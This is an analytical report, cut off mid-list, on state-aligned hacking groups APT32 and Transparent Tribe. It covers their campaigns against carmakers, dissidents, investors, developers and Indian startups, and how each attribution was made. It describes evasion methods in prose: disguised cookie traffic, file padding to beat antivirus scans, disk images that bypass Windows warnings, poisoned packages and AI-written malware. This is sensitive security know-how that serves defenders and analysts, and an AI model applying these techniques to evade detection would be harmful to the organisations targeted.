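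The BfV's warning carries more weight than one from a company selling protection, but it does not necessarily confirm the BMW story independently. BMW's team may already have been watching the intruders by the summer, and the service could have been reacting to what it learned from that case. The car industry was a new interest for APT32. The Daily Swig's *Suspected Vietnamese cyber-spies targeting dissidents in Germany* quotes a researcher who worked with German news outlets on an investigation of the group. He said it mainly targeted organizations connected to Vietnam, including religious groups, and that the attacks on car companies "caught everybody by surprise".

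### German official publications in 2025 and 2026

*Im Schatten des Cyberspace* (2025), the survey of state hackers that the BfV published that August, does not mention Vietnam, Turkey, India or Pakistan. It has chapters on Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, but introduces them with the words "countries such as", so it does not present the list as complete. The BfV's deputy head, Sinan Selen, singled out Russia and China when he spoke to the press in September 2025 about growing attacks on German businesses, according to Yeni Şafak's *Russia, China stepped up cyberattacks targeting German businesses, spy agency says* (2025).

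Members of the German parliament then asked the federal government which states were especially active in economic espionage against German companies and research institutes. The government replied in January 2026 with *Wirtschaftsspionage und Einflussnahme ausländischer Akteure in Deutschland* (Bundesregierung, 2026). The open part of the reply names only Russia and China. It describes Russian interest in the arms industry and logistics, and broad, professional Chinese operations against fields such as semiconductors and marine technology. The government classified the rest, saying it would reveal what Germany's foreign intelligence service knows.

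This is weak evidence that Vietnam has stopped, or that Turkey, India and Pakistan never started. The government's open answer on the most active states also omits Iran and North Korea, to which the BfV had devoted whole chapters five months earlier, so the absence of a smaller hacking power means very little. The government also warned that many cases never come to light and that companies keep others quiet to protect their reputations. German companies have no general duty to report cyberattacks to federal authorities, and the government has no figures of its own for the damage.

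Turkey does appear in one state-level publication, the 2025 report on Berlin's domestic intelligence work published by the city's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin. In it, officials name Russia, China, Iran and Turkey as the main countries whose intelligence services are active in the city, and include cyberattacks among those services' methods. Berlin is a center of politics and exile communities as well as business, so this is evidence of Turkish intelligence activity in general but does not show that Turkish hackers steal from companies.

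### Bloomberg's comparison with China

Two weeks after BR's report, Bloomberg offered a broader explanation for the attacks on carmakers. The South China Morning Post (*How Vietnamese hackers are following China's lead to steal intellectual property*), The Japan Times (2019) and the insurance trade press all carried Bloomberg's article, so they count as a single source.

Bloomberg's main source was the American security company CrowdStrike, which said Vietnam's economic espionage began in 2012 and rose sharply from 2018. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers called it "kind of like a mini-China story", in which a country at an earlier stage of development uses hacking to become more competitive. The experts Bloomberg interviewed thought Vietnam had copied some of China's methods on a much smaller scale. CrowdStrike's profile of APT32, which it calls *Ocean Buffalo*, still lists intellectual property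 theft among the group's objectives.

In the article, an anonymous researcher said that APT32 had created fake web domains for Toyota and Hyundai. John Hultquist of FireEye had seen suspected APT32 hackers register domains resembling those of car companies, and he took this as a sign of continuing interest in foreign carmakers that do business in Vietnam. Hackers register such domains to prepare for phishing, so the domains are evidence of intent, but they don't show that anyone clicked on a link or that any designs were stolen.

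Bloomberg's experts also disagreed about the group's motives. Sebenius reports several explanations, including improving Vietnamese products, gaining an edge in negotiations and checking compliance with regulations. Eric Rosenbach, a former Pentagon official, thought Vietnam might be building its capabilities "either for economic interests or outright theft of intellectual property". The headline in the South China Morning Post mentions only theft. Vietnam's foreign ministry did not respond to Bloomberg, but a government spokeswoman had earlier called the allegations about carmakers "unfounded".

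### Did the hackers work for VinFast's benefit?

VinFast belongs to the Vietnamese conglomerate Vingroup, which opened its first car factory in June 2019. Several experts and journalists have suggested that APT32 attacked foreign carmakers to help it. Their argument has four premises:

1. APT32 turned to carmakers just as Vietnam was starting to build its own cars.
2. VinFast needed know-how that it did not have.
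3. The Vietnamese government wanted a domestic car industry to succeed.
4. APT32 could get at the know-how by breaking into foreign carmakers.

Dror-John Röcher of the German security company DCSO found the timing persuasive. According to Diễn Đàn's repost, he said that the group moved into the car industry right after Vietnam decided to build VinFast cars. Sources disagree about when the group made that move. Automobilwoche puts it in early 2019, while ZDNet reported that the group had attacked the industry incessantly since 2017. VinFast also had several milestones, so it would not be very surprising if an attack fell near one by coincidence. General Motors agreed in 2018 to transfer its Vietnamese operation to VinFast, the factory opened in June 2019, and the company planned its first deliveries for that September.

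VinFast was about to open its factory in the spring of 2019, so it would already have settled the design of its first cars and ordered the machines to build them. Anything taken from BMW that spring could have helped solve production problems or develop later models, but it could hardly have been the basis of the first ones.

VinFast's need for know-how is easier to accept. It was a new company competing with rivals that had decades of experience, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that German manufacturers supplied almost 100% of what it used. The government's interest is also plausible, given the manufacturing goals that FireEye cited. ZDNet compares the attacks to China's use of hacking to build up its aircraft industry and writes of stolen knowledge going to "state-funded corporations", but Infosecurity Magazine describes VinFast as privately owned. Even if the government wants VinFast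 to succeed, that doesn't show that its hackers take the company's orders or give it their files.

The fourth premise is the weakest. The hackers got into BMW, but ZDNet reported that the breach was at a branch, and BR reported that they did not reach the systems at headquarters. Toyota's breach in Japan affected sales companies. Neither a branch nor a sales company is an obvious place to find engineering drawings. Even if APT32 had found some, it would have had to pass them to VinFast's engineers in a usable form, and none of the press accounts contains evidence that it did. The accounts also don't suggest that VinFast asked for the attacks or knew about them.

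The most direct objection is that VinFast already had permission to use BMW's technology. According to Automobilwoche, its first two model lines were built under licence from BMW. A licensee has little reason to steal drawings it has paid for, and some reason not to offend the company that supplied them. No one has publicly identified a stolen design in a VinFast car, and a resemblance to a BMW would not prove theft, because the licence already accounts for it.

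The same facts fit other motives. FireEye's three possible uses for stolen access were law enforcement, anti-corruption work and intellectual property theft. The licence suggests a fourth use, in negotiations, since someone bargaining with BMW over fees, parts or a future model would want to know the lowest price it would accept. Toyota and Hyundai may have been targeted for a similar reason, because officials who set taxes and rules for foreign carmakers would benefit from knowing their plans.

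Supporters of the VinFast theory can reply that a licensee may still want what the licence leaves out. Carmakers usually license particular models, and seldom their newest. VinFast might have wanted BMW's next generation of technology, its test results, the prices it paid suppliers, or enough knowledge of how BMW develops cars to manage without BMW. This is a good reply, and it also addresses the problem of timing, because a theft in 2019 could still have helped with cars planned for later years. And a BMW licence would not have given VinFast Toyota's or Hyundai's technology.

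The reply offers a possible motive for VinFast's supporters in the government, but evidence of access or handover is still missing. It also makes the theory harder to check, since test results and supplier prices leave no visible trace in a finished car. FireEye's "moderate confidence" seems about right for the claim that APT32 wanted to help Vietnam's car industry in some way. The narrower claim that it stole designs for VinFast deserves much less confidence. If BR's unnamed expert was right about what the hackers took, the attempt on BMW failed whatever its purpose.

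## What outside tracking shows about APT32's sponsor and its targets since 2020

Facebook came closest to identifying APT32's members in December 2020, when it linked the group to an IT company in Ho Chi Minh City. Facebook had evidence that FireEye and Cybereason lacked, because the hackers were using its platform to approach their targets. None of the press accounts of the car attacks identified the group's members.

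### Facebook's link to CyberOne

In *Taking Action Against Hackers in Bangladesh and Vietnam*, Gleicher and Dvilyanski (2020) reported that Facebook had linked APT32 to CyberOne Group, a company also known as CyberOne Security, Hành Tinh Company Limited and Diacauso. Facebook removed APT32's accounts, blocked links to its websites and warned the people it believed were targets. The targets included Vietnamese activists at home and abroad, the governments of Laos and Cambodia, and businesses in industries such as information technology, agriculture, hospitality and cars.

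The hackers posed as activists, businesses and possible romantic partners. They built pages for these false identities on other internet services so that a suspicious target who searched for the name would find something. They also put Android apps in Google's Play Store that asked for enough permissions to spy on the phone's owner.

Facebook published eight web domains, two rules for detecting the group's malware, and the fingerprints of two malicious files. One of the domains, nhansudaihoi13.org, refers in Vietnamese to the personnel of the 13th Party Congress, which was then weeks away. This material helps researchers recognize APT32's tools, but it does not connect those tools to CyberOne.

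The evidence for that connection is still private. Gleicher told Reuters (Stubbs and Pearson, 2020) that his team had technical evidence linking CyberOne's Facebook page to accounts used in the hacking. He said it included online infrastructure, malicious code and hacking techniques, but refused to give details because that would make the group harder to track. Researchers at FireEye and ESET agreed that the activity Facebook had found matched APT32, but they did not confirm that the hackers worked at CyberOne.

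A person running CyberOne's Facebook page told Reuters, "We are NOT Ocean Lotus", and called the accusation a mistake. Vietnam's foreign ministry did not immediately respond, but had previously denied any connection to the group's attacks. CyberOne claimed on its website to have about 200 employees, and its careers page advertised for people with hacking skills and experience analyzing malware. The careers page disappeared shortly after Reuters contacted the company. This looks suspicious but is inconclusive, because honest security-testing firms advertise for the same skills and a newly accused company might take down its careers page for many reasons.

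Facebook was also in a dispute with the Vietnamese government, which was threatening to ban it unless it accepted censorship demands. Earlier that year, Facebook had agreed to censor more "anti-state" posts after its servers in the country went offline. The dispute gave Facebook a reason to embarrass the government but also a reason to avoid provoking it further, so it is hard to say which way any bias would run. Facebook told Reuters that it did not have enough evidence to attribute APT32 to anyone beyond CyberOne.

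If the link to CyberOne is correct, APT32 probably had an employer and an office, which would fit the regular working hours that Dahan noticed in Cobalt Kitty. The link would not show whether CyberOne was a ministry's front, a contractor or a private seller of stolen files, or whether a few employees were hacking without the company's knowledge. ESET now refers to "the company believed to be used as a front", which goes further than Facebook did because it implies that someone else was behind the company. No one has published a contract, a payment or an official's order that would settle this.

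These possibilities also differ in who would receive stolen industrial knowledge. An intelligence unit would normally hand what it stole to the government. A contractor could have several customers, and might supply dissidents' emails to a ministry and a carmaker's drawings to a private firm. No public evidence shows CyberOne doing this.

### Dissidents, activists and the Wuhan government

The case for a state sponsor therefore still depends mostly on whom APT32 attacks. Amnesty International's *Click and Bait* (2021) says attacks on human rights defenders and civil society are a significant part of the group's activities. It cites the security company Volexity, which revealed in 2017 that the group had compromised more than 100 websites, including many belonging to Vietnamese human rights organizations. Others have linked the group to a 2018 attack on LICADHO, a human rights organization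 in Cambodia.

One target was Bui Thanh Hieu, a Vietnamese blogger living in Germany. He had criticized the government's conduct in the South China Sea, and police in Vietnam had arrested him in 2009 on a propaganda charge, according to the University of Washington. The Committee to Protect Journalists interviewed a journalist named Mai who had received an email that looked legitimate but contained malware (CPJ, 2021). Die Zeit and BR had reported that the hackers used the same method against Hieu. The hackers also sent VOICE, an overseas organization that supports Vietnamese activists, a document that gave them control of the computer of anyone who opened it.

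APT32's attempts in early 2020 to break into the Wuhan city government and China's Ministry of Emergency Management also suggest a government customer. COVID-19 was first spreading in Wuhan at the time, and officials in Vietnam, which borders China, needed to know how bad the outbreak was and whether Beijing was telling them everything. A Vietnamese company seems unlikely to have paid for the same information.

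All of this is good evidence that APT32 collects information for the Vietnamese state. It is weaker evidence that officials choose the targets, because a contractor could guess from news reports which bloggers interest the police.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vietnamese State Hackers Deploy Coin Miners to Victims*, Microsoft found that in July and August 2020 the group attacked public and private organizations in France and Vietnam and installed programs that used their computers to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. Microsoft thought the hackers might want extra revenue, or might hope that defenders would mistake them for ordinary criminals and not investigate further. Seeking revenue would suit a private business better than a ministry. Disguise would suit either, and seems more likely given how carefully the group was hiding in other ways. It sometimes sent its phishing message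 to only one person in an organization, and it corresponded with some victims to persuade them to open the attachment.

Public reports about APT32 became much rarer after Facebook's announcement, but the hacking continued. *OceanLotus*, a page of news on the group from the Taiwanese outlet iThome, includes a September 2024 article reporting that APT32 had access to a Vietnamese human rights organization's computers for more than four years. Researchers found traces of the intrusion on four of them, where scheduled tasks kept the malware running. The intrusion therefore probably began before Facebook named CyberOne, and it evidently continued afterward.

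### SPECTRALVIPER and the construction company

ESET's *Vietnam-aligned OceanLotus pivots to spy on domestic targets* (2026) summarizes the most detailed public study of APT32's recent work. ESET followed two operations between mid-2024 and March 2026. Both used the SPECTRALVIPER backdoor, which Elastic Security Labs first described in 2023 after finding it in an attack on Vietnamese businesses.

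SPECTRALVIPER contacts its command-and-control server over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that web browsers use. It puts an encrypted description of the infected computer inside a cookie, a short piece of text that a browser sends back to a website. One of the names it uses for this cookie is the same one that many websites use to record a visitor's privacy choices. A company that decrypts its employees' web traffic for inspection would therefore see fairly ordinary-looking traffic.

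When the intruders have infected several computers on one network, they can use one copy of SPECTRALVIPER as an orchestrator, which receives commands from outside and passes them to the other infected computers through named pipes, a Windows feature that lets programs exchange data. The other computers don't need to contact the intruders' server, so defenders who only watch traffic leaving the company could find the orchestrator and miss the rest.

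The programmers left internal names in two samples of the backdoor by mistake, and ESET used them to reconstruct part of its structure. The names indicate a framework called XGU, with separate components for remote control, for spreading commands between machines and for running code inside other programs. APT32 had relied largely on public tools in Cobalt Kitty, but the framework suggests that the group now has programmers who maintain a substantial body of their own code.

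The first victim ESET reported was a Vietnamese corporation that builds infrastructure and transport projects. ESET did not see how the intruders got in, but suspects that they exploited flaws in a Microsoft SQL database server reachable from the internet. They then installed several variants of the SPECTRALVIPER backdoor, apparently adapting them to different computers. To start it, they used renamed copies of a genuine, digitally signed program, including one called AutoCAD242.exe, after the drafting software that a construction company would be expected to have.

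ESET gives conflicting dates for this intrusion. In its summary, the intrusion runs from mid-2024 to February 2026, but in a later passage it ends in January 2026, and in the detailed account it starts "as early as November 2024". The mid-2024 start may be based on the intruders' servers. One of ESET's tables lists three of them as first appearing in July 2024, though another gives 2025 dates for two of the three. Even if the intrusion lasted only from November 2024 to January 2026, the intruders were in the network for about fourteen months.

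ESET does not report which files the hackers took. A construction corporation would have engineering drawings, but also bids, contracts and records of dealings with officials. The purpose of the theft is therefore unclear, as in the cases FireEye described in 2017. But this victim is Vietnamese, so the hackers could not have been trying to help Vietnam catch up with a foreign rival.

### The tampered FireAnt updates

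The second operation reached its victims through FireAnt, a Vietnamese company that runs one of the country's leading platforms for stock investors. Its MetaKit program supplies market prices to investors' analysis software. On October 2, 2025, ESET detected a malicious file coming from MetaKit's update address. The address led to FireAnt's genuine server, so the hackers had apparently gained control of that server or the files on it.

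MetaKit made the rest easy because it did not verify its updates. A software maker can use a secret key to sign each update, producing a signature that depends on every byte of the file. The program on the customer's computer checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to create one. If someone replaces the update, the signature no longer matches and the program does not install it. Without this check, MetaKit ran the hackers' file as though FireAnt had made it.

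Signing the updates would probably have stopped this attack, provided FireAnt kept its secret key off the update server and the hackers didn't steal it. MetaKit also downloaded its updates without encryption, so someone who controlled a network between FireAnt and an investor could have replaced the file in transit, though ESET didn't see APT32 do this. Encryption would have prevented that, but it would not have protected anyone from a malicious file on the genuine server.

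The false update was only a downloader. It sent basic information about the computer to a server and requested another file. The hackers could then decide whether the computer was worth infecting with the SPECTRALVIPER backdoor. ESET found a few investors who had received the false update, and only a small subset of them had received the backdoor. Both numbers come from ESET's telemetry, so the true ones may be much higher. The difference between them is still a good sign that the hackers were choosing whom to spy on.

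The attackers seem to have tested the method first. The October 2 downloader was undisguised and fetched an old copy of SPECTRALVIPER using servers from an earlier campaign. By October 17 they had a heavily disguised version that fetched new copies. They set up a server at financemachinelearning.com, a name likely to blend into an investor's web traffic. ESET saw no malicious updates after March 9, 2026. It tried several times to warn FireAnt but never received a reply.

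### ESET's explanation for the domestic targets

ESET thinks both operations may be connected to Vietnam's anti-corruption campaign, known as the Blazing Furnace. Since 2016 the campaign has led to trials of party officials and of businesspeople accused of bribing them. Two presidents have resigned since 2023 after the public associated them with corruption scandals, and the Communist Party reportedly disciplined 9,600 members in 2025 for corruption, economic crimes and abuse of power. In late October 2025, Vietnam's financial regulator revealed that about 70 major companies had misreported bond sales over the previous decade, and the main stock index fell 5.5%.

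FireAnt's false updates began a few weeks before that announcement. ESET reasons that investigators must have been looking into the stock market by then, and that APT32 was probably helping them. More tentatively, it writes that the group "could be somehow associated" with the wider fight against corruption.

The explanation is plausible, because Vietnamese investigators have been active in both construction and bond sales, and in 2017 FireEye had already listed anti-corruption work among APT32's possible purposes. But ESET does not identify the investors who received the backdoor or report that any of them later faced an investigation, so the argument rests on timing. Many other people would like to read a prominent investor's files, including someone who wants to trade on the information. Police could also have used a court order, although hacking is less likely to alert the suspect.

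ESET also argues that these cases are part of a general shift, in which APT32 has become more selective abroad and paid more attention to Vietnam, but it cannot tell whether the change is temporary or long-term. There are reasons to doubt the shift. The group has always spied at home, and four of the nine companies in FireEye's table for 2014 to 2016 were in Vietnam. ESET's evidence consists largely of two operations. One of the SPECTRALVIPER servers on its own list, first seen in October 2025, had the address leadingfilipinoteams.com. ESET believes that the hackers choose such names to blend in with a particular victim's traffic, so this one hints at a possible target in the Philippines.

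### Chinese reports of continued spying abroad

Three Chinese security companies describe APT32 as very active in China during the same period. Antiy's *Analysis of OceanLotus Organization's Targeted Phishing Attacks Against Key Targets in China* covers emails sent since the second half of 2025 to people working in defense, politics, diplomacy and think tanks. One email, dated October 30, 2025, claimed to come from a provincial defense office and asked for suggestions on the next five-year plan for civil air defense. The attachment contained a disk image, a file that Windows opens as if it were a separate drive and that some security products cannot look inside. Clicking on what looked like a document installed remote-control malware written in the programming language Rust. Antiy found further samples from January 2026. If Antiy's attribution is right, APT32 was attacking Chinese defense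 staff in the same weeks it was selecting investors through FireAnt.

QiAnXin describes more ambitious operations against the domestic computers and operating systems that Chinese government offices are adopting in place of foreign ones. In one case the hackers got into an internal network by phishing, then tried and failed to guess the password of the server that manages its security software. Nearly a month later they apparently broke into the server using a zero-day. They then used the server to send malicious updates to computers running both Windows and the Chinese systems. QiAnXin calls this the first known supply-chain attack on the domestic platform.

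APT32 had also prepared malware specifically for those systems. The group blanked three bytes near the beginning of the file that Linux normally uses to identify the type of program. Ordinary versions of Linux refuse to run the altered file, but the Chinese systems run it normally. Researchers who tried it on a standard Linux machine might have concluded that it was broken.

FireEye and Cybereason never reported APT32 needing a zero-day, so using one would be a step up in skill, but QiAnXin only suspects that the hackers did. A flaw in a little-studied Chinese security product is also likely to be easier to find than one in Windows, and a team at RAND's OC3 level could plausibly have found it. In October and November 2025, APT32 was apparently running operations against FireAnt's investors, the construction company and several sets of Chinese targets. This many simultaneous operations may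 be better evidence of APT32's size than of its skill, since a large organization can run many OC3 operations at once.

Most of this spying seems to have been political, but some of it was economic. In July 2025, QiAnXin found the group sending phishing emails to organizations that work on cooperation between China and Africa. QiAnXin connects this to that year's American tariffs, which hurt export-dependent economies in Southeast Asia and gave them reason to seek other markets. It refers to the sponsor as "a country in Southeast Asia", but cites Vietnamese state media on Vietnam's growing interest in Africa. It also reports that APT32 had been trying to learn about China's future trade policy. This would be economic espionage, but it wouldn't provide product designs for Vietnamese manufacturers to copy.

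The Chinese companies have something to gain from these reports. QiAnXin points out that the hackers' latest Windows malware shuts itself down when it detects QiAnXin's own product, which reflects well on the product. China and Vietnam also have competing claims in the South China Sea, and a Chinese company is unlikely to suffer for accusing Vietnam's hackers. Antiy and QiAnXin both recognize APT32 partly by malware they had already attributed to it, so one wrong attribution may lead to others. But they published technical details from separate cases, and it would be surprising if every attribution were wrong, given that ESET also describes the group as mainly targeting China and Southeast Asia.

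### Attacks through developers' tools

Some of the reported attacks used software that programmers download for their work. The Chinese company ThreatBook found that APT32 had opened an account on GitHub, the main website for sharing source code, on October 10, 2024. The account's owner claimed to be a security researcher at a leading Chinese financial technology company and copied various security tools to the account to make it look authentic. Later that month, the owner published two projects that offered extra features for Cobalt Strike, which Chinese security researchers commonly use. This made the projects good bait, although their descriptions read like machine translation.

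The malicious code ran when a victim opened the project in Microsoft's Visual Studio, a program for writing software, even if they never ran the new tool. The code was in a settings file that Visual Studio loads automatically and overwrites on closing, which removes the code. The malware received commands through the note-taking service Notion, whose traffic few companies would find strange. The hackers later deleted both projects, but other researchers had already copied them into their own collections and recommended them on blogs.

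ThreatBook examined other samples from the same wave of attacks. Some checked the computer's name and continued only if it matched a particular large technology company. This is the closest any report on APT32 since 2020 comes to evidence of an interest in industrial technology. But ThreatBook does not name the companies or report that the hackers got into any of them. The hackers could have wanted source code, information about the companies' customers, or a route to other targets.

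*OceanLotus suspected of using PyPI to deliver ZiChatBot malware*, by the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes a similar attack whose author is much less certain. In July 2025, three packages appeared on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download ready-made code. All three worked as described, but two also contained a dropper, a program that installs other malware. The third contained nothing malicious but automatically installed one of the other two, so a programmer who read its code carefully would have found no problem.

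The malware, which Kaspersky named ZiChatBot, worked on Windows and Linux and would run any code the hackers sent it. It took its instructions from a channel on the chat service Zulip and replied with a heart emoji when it had carried them out.

Kaspersky's software found a 64% similarity between this dropper and one Kaspersky had analyzed in an earlier report on APT32. The percentage measures how alike the two files are, not the probability that APT32 made the packages. Kaspersky's analysts also found that both droppers used nearly identical methods to decrypt and unpack their contents, which strengthens the case. But programmers copy and sell code, and Kaspersky concludes only that the packages "may be linked" to the group. ESET wrote that it could not verify the attribution and had seen no victims.

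Kaspersky had seen no infections either, but it treats the packages as evidence that APT32 is widening its reach because Python programmers everywhere could have downloaded them. That doesn't show wider targeting, since anything on PyPI is available worldwide and the hackers may have intended to send the link to only a few people. Kaspersky also says its earlier reports found the group expanding into the Middle East, which would be better evidence, but it gives no details.

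This method is a serious risk to software companies, whoever was behind the packages. Code that a programmer installs usually runs with that programmer's permissions, so it can often read the source code on the machine and any stored passwords for the company's code repository and cloud accounts. Many companies also have servers that download packages and build products automatically, and malware on one of these servers could end up in the software the company sends to customers. AI developers are especially exposed because so much AI research uses Python. A researcher who can load a model's weights for an experiment may have login credentials on the same computer that an intruder could use to copy the weights.

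The defenses are well known but inconvenient. A company can let its programmers install only packages it has reviewed, and can check that each download matches the approved version. Its staff can open unfamiliar projects on an isolated computer that holds no useful passwords. ThreatBook's case suggests that security teams need these rules too, since they are the most likely to try a new hacking tool.

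### How telemetry can create an apparent shift

ESET and the Chinese companies ThreatBook, QiAnXin and Antiy could disagree about where APT32 puts most of its effort even if each describes its own cases accurately. The Chinese companies have many customers in China, so they would report a lot of activity there even if the group worked mostly in Vietnam.

The pattern of intrusions a security company sees can also change even if the hackers' behavior stays the same. Suppose that APT32 breaks into 100 organizations in China and 20 in Vietnam every year. A foreign security company protects 5% of the Chinese organizations and 25% of the Vietnamese ones, so it sees about five intrusions in each country. Chinese organizations then start replacing foreign software, and the company is left protecting only 1% of them. The following year it sees about one intrusion in China and five in Vietnam. Its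 researchers might well report, wrongly, that APT32 has turned toward domestic targets.

These numbers are invented, but Chinese offices are replacing foreign systems, and QiAnXin describes APT32 attacking the computers they are moving to. Those computers are probably harder for ESET, a Slovak company, to observe. ESET does not publish how many customers it has in each country or how those numbers have changed, so outsiders cannot correct for this.

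ESET has strong evidence that APT32 has recently been active in Vietnam. Its claim that the group has cut back abroad is much weaker, and the reports from China are evidence against it, at least for targets there. The claim may be true of more distant targets. Neither ESET nor the Chinese companies describe a recent intrusion at a European or American company, which might mean that APT32 has lost interest in such companies, that it has become better at hiding, or that its victims have not disclosed the intrusions.

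### Reports since June 2026

ESET (2026) has since published a survey of state-aligned hacking between April and September 2026, which has no section on APT32 or Vietnam. ESET notes that the survey contains only a subset of the intelligence it provides to customers, and both operations in its June study had ended by March. The omission is therefore weak evidence about whether the group has stopped or moved elsewhere.

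The Hacker News' *Suspected Vietnam-Linked Hackers Target Southeast Asia in South China Sea Espionage Campaign* (November 2026) is more relevant. It covers findings by the security company SOCRadar about a previously undocumented group that SOCRadar calls WeaveLotus. In August and September 2026, the group broke into five organizations in Thailand and the Philippines and scouted government bodies in Indonesia, looking for information on military agreements and the South China Sea.

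Instead of APT32's usual phishing, WeaveLotus mostly exploited known types of flaws in web applications or logged in with unchanged default passwords. At a Thai legislative body, it logged in to a reporting program with the default administrator username and password. At a Thai military organization, it downloaded records and used software to extract English and Thai text from images. It also tried and failed to access surveillance video feeds.

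SOCRadar links the group to Vietnam because of Vietnamese comments in its code, its choice of targets, its custom scripts and working hours that match Vietnam's time zone. The working hours are weak evidence, since Thailand, Laos, Cambodia and western Indonesia share that time zone. The comments are stronger evidence, although a careful impostor could have added them.

If SOCRadar is right, Vietnam-aligned hackers were still breaking into foreign networks several months after the operations that ESET studied. WeaveLotus might be part of APT32 under another name or a separate team with its own instructions. If it is separate, APT32 could have turned toward domestic targets, as ESET believes, while other hackers took over some of the foreign work. The five intrusions targeted military, government and legislative bodies, and SOCRadar does not suggest that the hackers wanted commercial technology.

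## Campaign reports on Pakistan-linked groups

APT32 hacked foreign companies from its early years. Transparent Tribe, the best-known group that researchers link to Pakistan, has mostly spied on Indian officials and soldiers. In 2026, however, security companies reported that it was also sending malware to Indian startups and possibly to telephone and energy companies in the region. These reports could be evidence that Pakistan is another state that steals from industry, depending on what the hackers wanted from the companies.

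### Transparent Tribe and SideCopy

Transparent Tribe, also called APT36, has been active since at least 2013. The Hacker News' *Transparent Tribe Launches New RAT Attacks Against Indian Government and Academia* (2026) describes it as state-sponsored and of Pakistani origin. SideCopy has been active since at least 2019, and researchers consider it a subdivision of Transparent Tribe, according to The Hacker News' *APT36 and SideCopy Launch Cross-Platform RAT Campaigns Against Indian Entities* (2026).

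Some of the more concrete evidence for the link to Pakistan comes from a security company's report distributed by Publicnow (2024). The company found a time zone setting of "Asia/Karachi" and an internet address belonging to a Pakistani mobile operator. An impostor could fake the time zone easily and the address with more difficulty. The choice of targets also suggests Pakistan, but it isn't conclusive alone, because China has a border dispute with India too and would want many of the same military papers. Together, the evidence makes a good case that the group is Pakistani. It doesn't show which government office, if any, gives the group orders, so "state-aligned" is a safer description than "state-sponsored".

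The group's methods have changed little. Cisco Talos describes fake military and defense websites as a core part of the group's operations. The group has also targeted students, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Transparent Tribe*. The 2024 report lists aerospace companies and defense contractors among its targets, so the group was already targeting some private firms before 2026. Sentinel Assam's *Experts unmask sinister Pak-linked cyber campaigns against India* says researchers have linked the group to spying on institutions in roughly 30 countries and have described it as persistent but less technically advanced than some rivals.

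### Lures for Indian startups

On February 4, 2026, the security company Acronis (2026) published research on lures that Transparent Tribe had designed around India's startups. SecuriTricks' *New year, new sector* (2026), a summary of the research, says the group seemed to be shifting its targeting toward companies that work with the police and provide open-source intelligence, which is information gathered from public sources.

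One lure was a disk image disguised as a meeting request. It mentioned Voldebug, a real Indian startup, and its founder, according to Rankiteo's *Voldebug*. The disk image contained a file that looked like a spreadsheet but was a shortcut, which tells Windows what to open. Clicking it displayed a harmless document while a hidden script installed a backdoor called Crimson RAT.

Windows marks files from the internet and warns users before opening them, but the disk image helped the hackers avoid this warning. Santiago Pontiroli of Acronis explained in the CyberWire podcast interview *Startup surge sparks spy interest* (2026) that Windows treats the contents of a disk image as if they were on a local drive and doesn't show the warning. The script also removed the marks, according to Hive Pro's *Transparent Tribe Targets India's Startup Ecosystem with Crimson RAT* (2026).

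Crimson RAT can take screenshots, copy files, record sound and shut down other programs. Its working part is only 80 to 150 kilobytes, but the hackers padded the file with junk to about 34 megabytes. Pontiroli said that antivirus products often initially scan only the first part of a file to save time. APT32 had padded one of its backdoors in Cobalt Kitty in a similar way.

Acronis attributed the campaign to Transparent Tribe with high confidence. The hackers had reused a server from the group's earlier campaigns, and Crimson RAT has long been associated with the group. Pontiroli still said that attribution can never be 100% certain.

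There is less evidence about the targets. According to Rankiteo's *Acronis*, the researchers discovered the campaign after someone in India uploaded suspicious files. They were therefore studying the bait, which mainly shows whom the hackers expected the recipient to trust. A police officer who had dealings with Voldebug might accept a meeting with its founder as readily as someone at another startup would. The hackers needed only Voldebug's name for the bait. Hive Pro lists the company's website under "Recent Breaches" but gives no evidence that anyone broke into the company.

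Pontiroli's explanation is that startups are connected to ministries but have weaker security, so a hacker can get government information through them and avoid the government's defenses. He called this his "assumption" or "hypothesis". It is reasonable, since a company that helps the police with investigations probably holds names and case details that an intelligence service would want.

### Malware written with AI

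In March 2026, Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues at the security company Bitdefender reported in *APT36* that the group had begun to produce malware with AI coding tools. They call the malware "vibeware", after "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program to an AI model and accepts the code with little checking. They found traces of AI code editors in the hackers' project files and emoji in the malware's internal messages. The group was producing new variants every day.

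Much of this malware was written in Nim, Zig and Crystal, programming languages that few people use. Security products recognize malicious programs partly by patterns typical of common languages such as C++, and a program rewritten in Crystal may not match any of them. This used to take a programmer who knew both languages, but an AI model can now do most of the rewriting.

The code was often poor. One program stole passwords from web browsers but couldn't send them anywhere, because its developers had left a placeholder where their server's address should have been. Another was supposed to report whether an infected computer was still online, but it reset the time of last contact just before checking it, so the computer always appeared online. The developers evidently did little testing, so these mistakes are weak evidence of what AI models can write for someone more careful.

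Schipor and colleagues call the change a "technical regression", because the group had previously relied on mature tools such as Cobalt Strike and Havoc, a free program with a similar purpose. But the hackers kept those tools as a backup. They also infected most of their victims with several programs at once, each written in a different programming language and communicating in a different way, so the intrusion would have continued even if a defender found one program or a bug disabled another. The hackers still did the spying themselves, typing commands by hand and making frequent errors.

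The researchers linked this activity to Transparent Tribe with medium confidence. Havoc and Cobalt Strike are weak evidence because they are publicly available. The best evidence is a program called warcode.exe, which loads Havoc into memory and had appeared in older campaigns. Some of the newer malware contained the username "kumar", a common Hindu name, which the researchers suspect was planted to mislead them. A false trail to India would have been believable because India has its own hacking groups.

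The main victims were the Indian government and its embassies, and the secondary targets were the Afghan government and "several private businesses". The researchers concluded from files they recovered that the hackers wanted documents about army personnel, diplomacy, government strategy and defense. They do not identify the businesses or say what the hackers took from them.

### PATCHCORD

Acronis' *PATCHCORD* (2026), published on August 13, covers attacks on Afghan telephone companies and on infrastructure organizations elsewhere in South Asia. The investigation began in June with an installer that looked like Afghan Telecom's software for tracking service requests. It contained a new backdoor, which Acronis named PATCHCORD. The backdoor altered the Chrome, Edge and Firefox shortcuts so that clicking one started the malware, which then opened the browser as usual.

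The hackers disguised another installer as software from an Indian hydroelectric company. A third looked like an update for defense ministry employees, and they distributed it from a website impersonating the agency that runs the Indian government's computer networks. They also left one of their servers open to the internet. On it Acronis found malware for the campaign, lists of passwords for guessing logins, and files whose names suggested router backups and phone call records. Acronis thinks the hackers may have stolen data from network equipment and mobile phones, but the file names alone don't prove it.

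Acronis has moderate confidence that PATCHCORD overlaps with Transparent Tribe "or a closely related Pakistan-linked threat actor". It gives four reasons:

1. The hackers concentrated on Afghan and Indian organizations.
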